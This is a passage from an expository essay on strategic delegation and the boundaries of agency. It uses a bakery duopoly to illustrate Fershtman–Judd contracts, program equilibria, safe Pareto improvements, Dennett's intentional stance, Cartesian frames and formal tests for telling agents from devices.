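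Suppose Ada and Eve, who owns the bakery across the road, sell identical buns at the same market. Each morning Ben decides how many trays to bake, and so does Eve's manager, without either seeing the other's choice. A tray costs £40 to make and sells for £100 minus £1 for every tray the two bakeries bring in total. The price is therefore P = 100 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ is Ben's output and q₂ is Eve's manager's.

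Both owners want only profit. But each may pay her manager according to a mixture, with weight w on profit and 1 − w on revenue. The manager then maximises

w·(P − 40)·q + (1 − w)·P·q = (P − 40w)·q

So he acts as if a tray cost £40w. If we write k for this apparent cost, Ben maximises (100 − k − q₂ − q₁)·q₁. This is zero when q₁ is 0 and when q₁ is 100 − k − q₂, and it peaks halfway between, so his best output is

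q₁ = (100 − k − q₂)/2

The same formula applies to Eve's manager, with the outputs exchanged. Four cases matter.

**If both managers maximise profit**, each has k = 40 and bakes 20 trays, the solution to q = (60 − q)/2. The price is £60, and each owner earns 20 × £20 = £400.

**Only Ada changes her manager's goal.** Eve's manager bakes (60 − q₁)/2 trays, so Ada's profit is ½(60 − q₁)·q₁. This is highest when q₁ is 30, and Eve's manager then bakes 15. Ben will bake 30 trays when he expects 15 from Eve if 30 = (100 − k − 15)/2, so k is 25 and w is 25/40 = 0.625. The price is £55. Ada earns 30 × £15 = £450 and Eve earns 15 × £15 = £225.

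**Both owners choose the best w.** If Eve's manager has an apparent cost of k, Ada's best output is (20 + k)/2, by the same calculation. Two managers with the same k each bake (100 − k)/3 trays. These outputs are equal when k is 28, so w is 0.7. Each manager bakes 24 trays, the price is £52, and each owner earns 24 × £12 = £288.

**Ben copies Ada's goal while Eve's manager has w = 0.7.** Here q₁ = (60 − q₂)/2 and q₂ = (72 − q₁)/2, so Ben bakes 16 trays and Eve's manager bakes 28. The price is £56, so Ada earns 16 × £16 = £256 and Eve earns £448.

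| Ben's w | w of Eve's manager | Trays (Ben, Eve's manager) | Ada's profit | Eve's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20, 20 | £400 | £400 |
| 0.625 | 1 | 30, 15 | £450 | £225 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 24, 24 | £288 | £288 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 16, 28 | £256 | £448 |

Whether Eve's manager has w = 1 or w = 0.7, Ada does better with a manager who doesn't quite share her goal. Ben's decision to bake 30 trays seems a mistake only if Eve's 15 trays are taken as fixed. Against 15 trays the most profitable output is 22½, which would earn Ada £506.25, but Eve's manager would have baked more than 15 if he had expected Ben to bake 22½.

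The owners are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by making her manager more aggressive, but when both do it, each earns £112 less than if neither had. Customers benefit because the price falls from £60 to £52.

Ada's advantage comes entirely from how her rivals respond. Fershtman and Judd find that an owner without competitors wants her manager to maximise profit, and that the best w approaches 1 as the number of competitors grows.

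The direction of the change also depends on how the firms compete. Suppose the bakeries sell slightly different buns and the managers choose prices instead of quantities. Each bakery sells 86 trays, minus one for each pound of its own price, plus half a tray for each pound of the other's. If both managers maximise profit, they charge £84 and each owner earns £1,936. But a manager who raises his price encourages the other to do the same, so both owners now want cautious managers. In equilibrium they set w at 1.15, so each manager acts as if a tray cost £46. The managers charge £88 and each owner earns £2,016.

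### Orders that leave nothing to the manager

In the quantity game, Ada could order Ben to bake exactly 30 trays instead of using a contract. If Eve's manager knew about the order and was still maximising profit, he would bake 15, and Ada would earn the same £450.

Fershtman and Judd point out that the owners might use such orders to escape their dilemma. If Ada orders Ben to bake 20 trays, Eve cannot make him bake fewer by changing her own manager's contract, so she can do no better than 20 trays as well. Each owner then earns £400. The equilibrium with w = 0.7 still exists, but the owners would have little reason to choose it.

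Fixed orders work badly when the owners don't know what demand will be. If there turn out to be twice as many customers, each extra tray lowers the price by only 50p. Managers with w = 0.7 notice this and bake 48 trays each, but a manager ordered to bake 24 still bakes 24. This is why the owners in Fershtman and Judd's model leave the choice to their managers. Fershtman and Judd call this "a delegation relationship, not a team relationship", because each manager does what is best for himself under his contract and doesn't share a payoff with the owner.

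### Secret contracts

Eve's manager bakes 15 trays because he knows what Ben's contract rewards. Suppose instead that he can't see the contract, and Ada just tells him that w is 0.625. If he believes her and bakes 15, Ada does better if she has secretly told Ben to maximise profit, because Ben then bakes 22½ trays and earns her £506.25 instead of £450. Eve's manager can work this out, so he has no reason to believe her. If he maximises profit too, the only expectations that fit everyone's incentives are the original ones, with 20 trays each.

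Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that a contract outsiders can't see can't commit the principal who wrote it if everybody knows that the principal and delegate have the same preferences about income and effort, and that some contract solves the ordinary problems of getting the delegate to do his job. When these conditions fail, as he thinks they usually do, a secret contract may commit the principal by accident. For example, the delegate may dislike risk more than the principal does, so that even the best contract for the principal leaves the delegate more cautious than the principal would be. Rivals could predict this caution without reading the contract.

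Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts. They defend this by saying that contracts change rarely, so managers would learn about them from experience, and that each owner wants the others to know.

A visible contract isn't enough if Ada can change it at the last moment. Once Eve's manager has settled on 15 trays, Ada would like to phone Ben and tell him to bake 22½, and Eve's manager will expect her to. A delegate that perfectly deferred to her would make the change without a call. So Ada can earn the £450 only if she gives up some of her retained authority or can't use it in time. This is awkward for the view that a delegate acts for its principal only while she can override it, because Ben serves Ada better when she can't override him.

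### Lying to one's own program

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) found the same effect with software in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*. In their model, each user tells a program her costs, and the programs play against each other many times. Each program tries to keep its regret low. Regret is the gap between what the program earned and what it would have earned by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight.

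One of their examples is a duopoly in which the price is 1 minus total output and the unit cost is ½. If both users report their costs honestly, each earns 1/36. A user who claims a cost of 3/8 while the other is honest earns 1/32. When both choose their reports strategically, they claim 2/5 and earn 1/50 each. This is the bakery game in smaller units. Multiplying the profits by 14,400 gives 400, 450 and 288. Telling an honest profit-maximising program that a tray costs £25 would get Ada the same result as giving Ben a weight of 0.625.

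In this model, Eve's program learns to bake less because Ada's keeps baking so much. No one reads anyone else's contract. The commitment comes from repetition and from Ada entering a cost once and not changing it.

Misreporting doesn't always leave users better off. Kolumbus and Nisan also studied games like matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Users usually have a reason to misreport in these games too, but when both do so in equilibrium, each gets exactly what they would have got if both had reported honestly.

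### Programs that read each other

A program can make its contract especially visible by letting others read its code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this in 2004. In his model, each player submits a program, and the programs receive each other's code as input and each output an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of this game of choosing programs.

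Suppose Ada and Eve both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, bake 15 trays. Otherwise, bake 20." The programs match, the price is £70, and each owner earns 15 × £30 = £450. If Eve submits anything else, Ada's program bakes 20 trays, and Eve can earn at most £400. So neither has a reason to change. (Competition authorities might take an interest.)

A program that copied Ada's goal would earn her less. Given a forecast of 15 trays from Eve, it would bake 22½, but Eve's program bakes 20 because the two programs don't match, so Ada can earn no more than £400. The program that earns her £450 doesn't represent profit and is about as simple as her reorder formula. A delegate that doesn't share the principal's goal can therefore serve her better, even if it has no goal.

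Comparing code in this way is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that if one program is in C++ and the other in Python, they won't cooperate, whatever their authors intended. The paper describes programs that instead try to prove that the other will cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that simulate each other. To prevent an endless chain of simulations, such a program cooperates outright with a small probability, ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and responds to the result. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains ten programs on average.

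### Substitute utility functions

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible result that gives each player more than she could guarantee for herself. But the players still have to agree on one of these results, and each may turn down an offer because she expects to do better without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for agreements that give no player this reason to refuse.

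In one example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or give way, and whether to raise an army. A side without an army loses heavily to a side with one, so by default both representatives raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they go to war. The countries can't predict what their representatives will do, which is partly why they appointed them.

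The countries could agree to forbid armies and to tell their representatives to treat two unarmed demands as being as bad as a war. The table gives the first country's values, then the second's.

| Representatives' choices | Value with armies | Value they are told to use without armies | Real value without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second gives way | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
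| First gives way, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both give way | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives now face the same game as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer expect them to play it the same way. If they would have gone to war before, they now both make unarmed demands, which harms nobody. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got anyway. So the agreement is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning it is certain to leave each country at least as well off as it would have been by default.

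We can use probabilities to calculate how much the countries might gain, though the argument doesn't depend on them. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative makes a demand with probability ¼, so war has a probability of 1/16. The agreement raises each country's expected value from ¾ to 1.

The representatives must not act on their countries' real goals. If they knew and cared that each country gets a payoff of 1 when both make unarmed demands, each would do better by making a demand, whatever the other did. Both would then always make demands and get 1 each. A country that would have got 2 by default would be worse off, so the agreement would no longer be safe.

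To prevent cheating, each country makes its instructions conditional on the other's, as in a program equilibrium. Each tells its representative to raise an army and demand the desert if the other country's instructions aren't of the same kind. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe Pareto improvement can be implemented in some program equilibrium, as long as the default gives each player at least what the others couldn't prevent her from getting.

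The argument assumes that the representatives ignore strictly dominated options, which do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. It also assumes that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because people respond to how options are labelled. A representative who would never risk a war might readily send a diplomat, even if his contract sets the same penalty for both. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that if such context matters, it should be part of the description of the game.

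They cite Sen's earlier work for comparison. Ben and Cleo acted on "as if" preferences themselves when they tidied the stockroom, whereas the countries give such preferences to someone else.

More recent work gets similar benefits without giving anyone a substitute goal. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use programs that "renegotiate". Each program computes what the default programs would have done, and if the result would be wasteful, both switch to an outcome that is better for both sides. In the desert, the programs could decide as usual whether to make demands, and if the result would be war, both would make unarmed demands instead.

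In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study "token games", in which the players choose symbols and commit to actions and payments that depend on those symbols. In one example, two drivers approaching each other can each swerve or not, and a crash is worth −9 to each of them. The drivers replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5, so the crash becomes worth −2 to each, and an outcome worth 5 to one driver and 1 to the other becomes worth 5 and 3. They can fund this because the original game contains a better outcome that neither would have reached alone.

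Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced improvements much more often than substitute utility functions did, but when several improvements were available, substitute utility functions tended to leave the players with less to disagree about.

People can play a token game themselves, so the benefit comes from changing the payoffs that guide the choice. One way to change those payoffs is to give a delegate a new goal.

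### A player and a move

We need Ben's utility function, not Ada's, to predict how many trays he will bake. If he has w = 0.625 and expects 15 trays from Eve, his function gives 30 trays and Ada's gives 22½. Eve's manager would predict the wrong number if he treated Ada and Ben as a single agent that wanted profit, which is a reason to treat Ben as a player.

It also makes it harder to say that Ben's goal is really Ada's. That was tempting with the planning program, which had a copy of her goal. But she doesn't want revenue for its own sake, so if Ben's mixture of profit and revenue is anybody's goal, it is his. (Someone who thinks an agent must generate its own goals can still object that she wrote it for him.)

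On the other hand, Ada chose 0.625 because it would earn her the most profit. She would have chosen 1 if Eve's bakery had closed, and more than 1 if the bakeries had competed on price. We can't explain why Ben cares about revenue without mentioning what Ada wants and whom she is competing with. Ada chose his utility function as her move in a game against Eve, which is a reason to treat him as an instrument.

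Both descriptions fit Fershtman and Judd's model, in which the owners first choose contracts and the managers then choose outputs. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) separates the two roles further. Its principal chooses which game a group of agents will play, and her preferences can be unrelated to theirs. The descriptions conflict only if an instrument can't be an agent, and the example of the nurse with the laudanum gives a reason to think it can. Similarly, a government may appoint a reckless general to frighten its enemies, but the general still plans the campaign.

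Being useful in this way doesn't make something a player either. A fixed order for 30 trays earns Ada the same £450 as Ben's contract, but Eve has no reason to try to influence it because it doesn't adjust to events. She does have a reason to try to influence Ben, who bakes five fewer trays if he learns in time that her manager will bring ten extra.

The countries in the desert need representatives who are more like Ben than like the order. They want somebody to decide when to make a demand and when to give way, because they can't work this out themselves. A substitute utility function would be useless to a representative who couldn't use it to choose well.

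## Whether the boundary depends on how the system is described

Ben was a player when we looked at the managers' choices of output, and one of Ada's moves when we looked at the owners' choices of contract. Perhaps the question of whether something is an agent or part of one never has an answer until we choose a description. A passenger who walks to the front of a train might move at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track, so asking how fast she is moving makes sense only if we say relative to what. On this view, agency is also relative to a frame, which is a choice of where to draw the line between a system and its environment. In one frame, the planning program is an agent and Ada is part of its environment. In another, the program is part of an agent that also includes Ada.

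Some textbooks on artificial intelligence take a view like this. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They call the notion "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". We could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when it perceives "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help us understand it. Another textbook chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, counts thermostats, teams of robots and society itself as agents. It treats the claim that an agent has goals as a modelling assumption that may or may not be appropriate.

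If the notion of an agent is a tool, we need to know when to use it and whether its success is evidence of anything about the system.

### The intentional stance

Dennett, who imagined the hibernation robot, distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its designer intended. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and expect it to do what would best satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true.

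An engineer might predict what the planning program will do by tracing the currents in its chips, and a technician might do so by reading its code. Ada might just reason that the program wants profit and knows about the festival, so it will order early.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. This is a reply to the objection that Ada's description is only a convenient fiction. His example is a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. But if most of the dots fit a pattern in which every row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, we can send a description of that pattern and a list of exceptions. It takes ten bits to specify one dot out of 900, so nine exceptions take 90 bits, and the whole message is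 still far shorter than 900 bits. If half the dots are exceptions, listing them cancels the saving.

He then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off, and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on, and otherwise it will be off. This rule lets us predict every cell perfectly. However, we could in principle build a computer out of patterns of cells and program it to play chess. To predict its next move from the rule, we might have to calculate a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. If we treat it as a player that wants to win, we only have to look for a good move. We might be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but we have far less to calculate.

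Dennett's machine plays chess against itself. From the design stance, it is one computer running one program. From the intentional stance, it is better described as two players, because white's moves make sense as attempts to beat black. Both descriptions are correct, and it is hard to see what further fact would settle whether the grid contains one agent or two.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises Dennett's position as being that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance models the system's behaviour from a given observer's point of view.

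This explains why the intentional stance suits the planning program better than the reorder formula. Suppose the stock can be anything from 0 to 99 bags, flour has ten possible prices, and there may or may not be a festival. A full list of the program's orders would have 100 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 entries. If we know the costs and the likely demand, we can replace the list with "it places the most profitable order". A full list for the formula would be just as long, but "order 50 bags if there are fewer than 20" already replaces it. Adding that the formula "wants" a full shelf makes the description longer without predicting anything new.

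*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* recommends a stricter rule, that we may describe a system as thinking and wanting things only if this unifies events that otherwise have little in common. The program might order early before a festival, order nothing when the price rises, and change mills when the usual one floods. These operations differ, but they all protect Ada's profit. A thermostat only ever does one sort of thing, so ascribing desires to it unifies nothing. The paper suggests that this rule would have kept Dennett from ascribing beliefs and desires to thermostats.

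### Four properties of an agent

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency into four properties: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system has any of these properties requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. A reference frame is the set of all four choices, including the choice of boundary.

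The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which we might count as part of her or part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. If a neural network controls a robot, we could take the agent to be the whole network or only its last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that important quantities, such as the agent's best policy, can change depending on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. In Ada's shop, we could count the forecasting code as part of the planning program or as something the program consults.

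A bird is the source of its flapping, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. We can make this distinction precise with a causal model, which lists variables and shows which affect which. But whether a model of a given system contains an agent may depend on which plausible list of variables we choose.

If a broken thermostat always sets the room to 20 degrees, we can say that its goal is to do so. We can even say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Shah makes a similar point, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. To exclude silly goals, we need a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or asking, as Dennett does, whether the description is useful.

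**Adaptation.** Ada's formula orders 50 bags when the stock is 15 and none when it is 30. The formula adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument, not a proof. They leave a mathematical definition of reference frames, and principles for choosing between them, to later work. Their claim that these choices are arbitrary is harder to accept.

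Barandiaran and colleagues could object that, on their definition, a system marks its own boundary, as a bacterium does by building its cell wall. Abel and colleagues could reply that somebody still had to choose to look for boundaries that systems build. That is true, but the choice was about what the word "agent" should mean.

The choices about goals and adaptation seem to be like choosing a standard for "tall", so they don't make agency relative in the way that velocity is. Once we define "tall" as over 180 cm, Ben's height settles whether he is tall, but however carefully we define velocity, we still have to say what it is relative to. Similarly, if we decide that only a change of rule counts as adapting, Ada's formula doesn't adapt, whoever looks at it.

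The choice of boundary differs from both, because it determines which thing we are asking about. We wouldn't be surprised, for example, if Ada were an agent and her left hand weren't. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may seem a special case, but reply that their argument doesn't depend on it, since the other three properties also require a choice.

Some of their claims are also weaker than their conclusion. Their claim about the source of action is only that two plausible lists of variables give different answers in some cases. Ben could still be an agent on every plausible list, just as a man of two metres is tall by any ordinary standard even though some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly short.

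### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, introduced in 2020, makes the choice of boundary mathematically precise. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* objects that traditional models assume one way of dividing up the world and don't let us switch to another. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set of possible worlds W as a triple (A, E, ·). A is the agent's set of options, and E is the set of possible states of the environment, which can include other people's choices. The function · takes an option a and a state e and gives the resulting world, a·e.

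Suppose a delegate can order flour or wait, Ada can open the shop or close it, and demand is high or low. This gives eight possible worlds, w₁ to w₈. If we treat the delegate as the agent, Ada's choice belongs to the environment, and the table has two rows and four columns.

| Delegate | Ada opens, high demand | Ada opens, low demand | Ada closes, high demand | Ada closes, low demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
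| Order | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ |
| Wait | w₅ | w₆ | w₇ | w₈ |

If we treat Ada and the delegate together as one agent, only demand is left in the environment. The table then has four rows and two columns.

| Ada and the delegate | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Order and open | w₁ | w₂ |
| Order and close | w₃ | w₄ |
| Wait and open | w₅ | w₆ |
| Wait and close | w₇ | w₈ |

The worlds are the same in both tables, but the two agents can guarantee different things. The pair can guarantee that the shop has ordered flour and is open, while the delegate can guarantee only that it has ordered flour.

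The delegate is a multiplicative subagent of the pair, which means it is like one member of a team. Let X be the delegate's options, Y Ada's options and Z the levels of demand, and let f(x, y, z) be the world that results from options x and y at demand level z. The pair's frame has options X × Y (all combinations of the delegate's options and Ada's) and environment Z. Moving Ada's choice into the environment gives the delegate's frame, which has options X and environment Y × Z.

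An additive subagent is the same agent after it has given up some of its options. Suppose Ada and the delegate promise the mill that the shop will be open whenever they order flour, so that the driver can deliver it. They can no longer order flour and close the shop, so their table loses its second row. Likewise, once Ada has fixed Ben's contract, she is an additive subagent of the owner she was before. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* describes additive subagents as having fewer options and multiplicative subagents as having less refined ones. The delegate's option to order is less refined than any of the pair's options because it doesn't settle whether the shop will be open.

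A delegate's position can involve both relations. After the promise to the mill, Ada can open regardless of what the delegate does, or only if the delegate orders her to.

| Delegate, after the promise | Ada always opens, high demand | Ada always opens, low demand | Ada opens only if it orders, high demand | Ada opens only if it orders, low demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | w₁ | w₂ | w₁ | w₂ |
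| Wait | w₅ | w₆ | w₇ | w₈ |

The shop is open in both w₁ and w₂, so ordering flour now lets the delegate ensure that the shop opens, which it couldn't do before. The pair gave up an option, and one of its members gained control as a result. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can analyse every subagent this way, as a member of a team that has first given up some options, although either step may change nothing.

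### Coarser descriptions

In the theory, an agent's options can also disappear when we describe the world in less detail. Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical rows as one row, because they give the agent the same choice, and treat identical columns as one column. Suppose we ignore the flour and record only whether the shop is open and whether demand is high. Worlds w₁ and w₅ are then the same, as are w₂ and w₆, w₃ and w₇, and w₄ and w₈. The delegate's two rows in the original table become identical, so the delegate has only one option, while the pair has the same two options as Ada alone.

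At this level of description, the delegate has nothing to decide, because the coarser table leaves out the only thing the delegate affects. The table therefore doesn't show that the delegate is merely a part of Ada.

None of these definitions mentions goals. Ben is a multiplicative subagent of the pair whether he wants Ada to make a profit or wants to ruin her. Garrabrant and colleagues think utilities would be fairly straightforward to add to the theory, but the relation between a subagent and a larger agent doesn't depend on them.

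A Cartesian frame doesn't require its agent to be able to choose, either. If we swap the rows and columns of the pair's table, demand becomes the agent, with the options "high" and "low", and Ada and the delegate become its environment. We could also give the reorder formula the options "order" and "wait", although it never weighs one against the other. So a Cartesian frame describes what something could bring about if it were free to choose, and we have to find out some other way whether it does choose.

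### Agents made of agents

Garrabrant and colleagues also discuss companies. A sales department may be a subagent of a company, and an assistant may be a subagent of both, but not of the finance department. Nothing in the theory stops the assistant from being an agent in one frame and part of an agent in another. (Franklin and Graesser's subagents had a similar double role.)

Two agents can each be a subagent of the other, though, so "subagent" can't mean "smaller piece". Suppose we record only whether Ada's shop gets flour, and she can order it, decide against it, or leave the decision to Ben. Ada and Ben together can bring about either result, and Ada is a multiplicative subagent of the pair. If she gives up the option of leaving it to Ben, she can still bring about either result, and what he would have done no longer matters. Her table is then the same as the pair's, so the pair is an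 additive subagent of Ada.

Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* uses a test closer to Dennett's. It concerns systems with at least two layers, where it is useful to think of both as agents. Ada's bakery may be such a system. The mill's owner might predict the bakery's orders best by treating it as a single customer that wants cheap flour. Cleo might predict who will work on Saturday by thinking about what Ben wants. If both descriptions are useful, Ben is an agent and also a component of one. The forecasting code is only a component, because we gain nothing by supposing that it wants anything.

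Kulveit says he knows of no good mathematical theory of such systems. Each theory discussed so far leaves something out. Cartesian frames relate a group's options to those of its members, but don't represent their goals. Team theory includes a goal, but every member has to share it. Social choice theory combines people's different preferences into a group's preferences. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it assumes the group and its members rank the same alternatives, whereas a group may have options that no member has alone. A theory for Ada's bakery would have to explain how a firm can pursue profit when one of its members mainly wants Saturdays off.

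### Whether some descriptions are better

Velocity is relative but not arbitrary. Someone on the platform who measures the passenger's speed as 105 km/h can subtract the train's speed to get the 5 km/h that her neighbours would measure. They all agree about when she will reach the front of the train. Cartesian frames are similar, since we can use a fixed rule to move Ada's choice into or out of the environment without changing the eight worlds.

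One description of what somebody wants may not convert neatly into another. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared different ways of interpreting a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks two interpretations can differ by more than this, and can even lead to different predictions while being equally good.

For example, suppose Cleo thinks Ben wants the shop to make money, and Dan thinks Ben wants Ada's approval. Over 100 days, they make the same prediction on 80 days and are right on 76 of them. On the other 20 days they disagree, and each is right ten times, for a total of 86 days each. If neither can find a pattern in the failures, neither can improve on this score. Dennett would say that Cleo and Dan may both have found a real pattern, and that no deeper fact decides which of them has found Ben's real desire.

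We might be able to settle the matter by examining Ben's brain just before he acts. Dennett accepts that such details would often favour one prediction, but says that anyone who uses them has given up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. He seems right about the stances, but that gives us no reason to stop at the intentional stance if we want to know what Ben will do when Ada is away. Cleo and Dan's tie is possible, but we would have to look hard for a pattern in their failures before concluding that there was none.

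In other cases, one description is clearly worse, as when treating Ada and Ben as one agent gave the wrong forecast of Ben's output. For two programs that follow a coordinator's built-in instructions, counting one agent or two may make no difference to our predictions, and then we can choose the more convenient count. So the number of agents is sometimes a matter of convenience, but this example doesn't show that it always is.

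Accuracy can't be the only standard, however, because with unlimited time the physical stance would always be the most accurate, and we would never have a reason to call anything an agent. Dennett therefore also considers how much effort a prediction takes. Engineers use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for most purposes because the calculations are easier and the errors are tiny. But the effort depends partly on who is predicting. Ada can't read the planning program's code, so she predicts it best by treating it as having goals. A technician who can run a copy of the program overnight may not need to. On Dennett's definition, the pattern that Ada uses is still real for the technician, because a short description exists whether or not the technician needs it.

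A boundary can be well defined and still be useless. Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but no science has a use for it. We could likewise define an agent that consists of Ada, her left-hand oven and a postman in Leeds, and list its options. Being able to draw that boundary doesn't make the boundary around Ada arbitrary.

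A choice between useful descriptions can still have practical consequences. *A Phylogeny of Agents* imagines a firm run entirely by AI systems, which we could describe as a market, as a system that predicts its inputs, or as a single utility maximiser. It claims that the firm could be aligned under one description and misaligned under another. If so, anyone who reports that the firm is aligned should also say which description they used. But if the firm has promised Ada flour by Friday, the choice of description doesn't affect whether the flour arrives.

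## Tests for telling a delegate from a subroutine

Ada best predicts her planning program by treating it as wanting profit, and her reorder formula by reading the rule. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this kind of comparison, which Dennett made informally, into a calculation. They describe a system both as a device, a rule that gives an output for each input, and as an agent, which does whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. They then calculate which description makes the system's behaviour more probable.

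### Agent or device

Let A be the probability of the observed behaviour if the agent description is right, and D its probability if the device description is right. Orseau and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equally likely at the start, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Suppose something makes ten moves on a grid, choosing each time among four directions. If we describe it as an agent heading for a certain balloon, each of its moves has a probability of 0.8. If we describe it as a device, we can predict its moves no better than by guessing, so each has a probability of 0.25. The odds in favour of the agent description are then (0.8/0.25)¹⁰ = 3.2¹⁰, or about 110,000 to 1.

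On most days in Ada's shop, the agent and device descriptions predict the same order, so those days don't help us choose between them. Suppose the agent description is "it places the most profitable order" and the device description is "it orders 50 bags when there are fewer than 20". Each gives a probability of 0.9 to the order it predicts and 0.1 to anything else. If the odds start even, they are still even after 300 such days. The predictions then differ three times, during a festival, a price rise and a flood at the mill. If the planning program places the most profitable order all three times, the odds that it is an agent become 9³ = 729 to 1. The odds that the formula is a device become the same if it follows its rule all three times.

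We could keep the device description of the program by adding "unless there is a festival". But Orseau and colleagues suggest giving longer descriptions less weight initially, halving the weight for every extra bit. If the exception takes ten bits to write, it divides the description's weight by 1,024. Each festival it predicts correctly then raises that weight by a factor of 9 relative to the original description, so the longer description overtakes the original only at the fourth festival.

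Orseau and colleagues point out, however, that a device description need never be much longer than the agent description, because it can be a short program that works out the most profitable order and places it. They propose to penalise descriptions for the time they take to compute as well as for their length. This matters for Ada's program, because "a device that works out the most profitable order" accurately describes how it was built.

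They tried the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four balloons. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
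| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

Because that balloon was hard to reach, the detour did not count heavily against the agent description. The method allows no third description, so the last result shows only which of two bad ones is less bad.

In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description did better than an agent description that allowed only one goal, but much worse than one that allowed the goal to change. A program that deferred to Ada would look much like the triangle to someone who didn't know she had changed her mind.

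The method presupposes Dennett's view that agency depends on which description predicts best, so it ignores whether a system controls when it runs. One of Orseau and colleagues' examples is a network inside AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The network returns a move when given a position, without looking ahead, so it is a subroutine. But "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the network's settings, so the method favours calling it an agent. Orseau and colleagues also assume that somebody has already picked out the system to be tested. The method can therefore favour calling Ada's program an agent, but it can't determine whether the program and Ada are two agents or one.

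### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation.) A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't change its size if the pipe were wider. A test that looks only at what the rock does might take it for an agent, since it stops the water as well as something that was trying to. *Discovering Agents* makes this objection to the method of Orseau and colleagues.

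Suppose the mill starts sending two bags for every one ordered, and Ada's delegates can learn this from the deliveries. The formula orders less often, because the shelf takes longer to empty. But its policy is still to order 50 bags when there are fewer than 20, so it fails the test. The planning program passes if it compares deliveries with orders and corrects its forecasts, so it starts ordering half as many bags. If its designers prevented its model of deliveries from changing, it fails too.

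Raising the price of flour would be a worse experiment. If the program takes the price as an input, its policy already determines what to order at each price, so a different order doesn't show that the policy has changed.

Kenton and colleagues express all this with causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In the shop, the order affects the stock and the stock affects the profit:

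order → stock → profit

For each of these variables they add a second one, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on those before it. The order's mechanism is the delegate's policy. The stock's mechanism includes how many bags the mill sends for each one ordered, and the profit's mechanism includes what customers will pay. They find agents roughly as follows.

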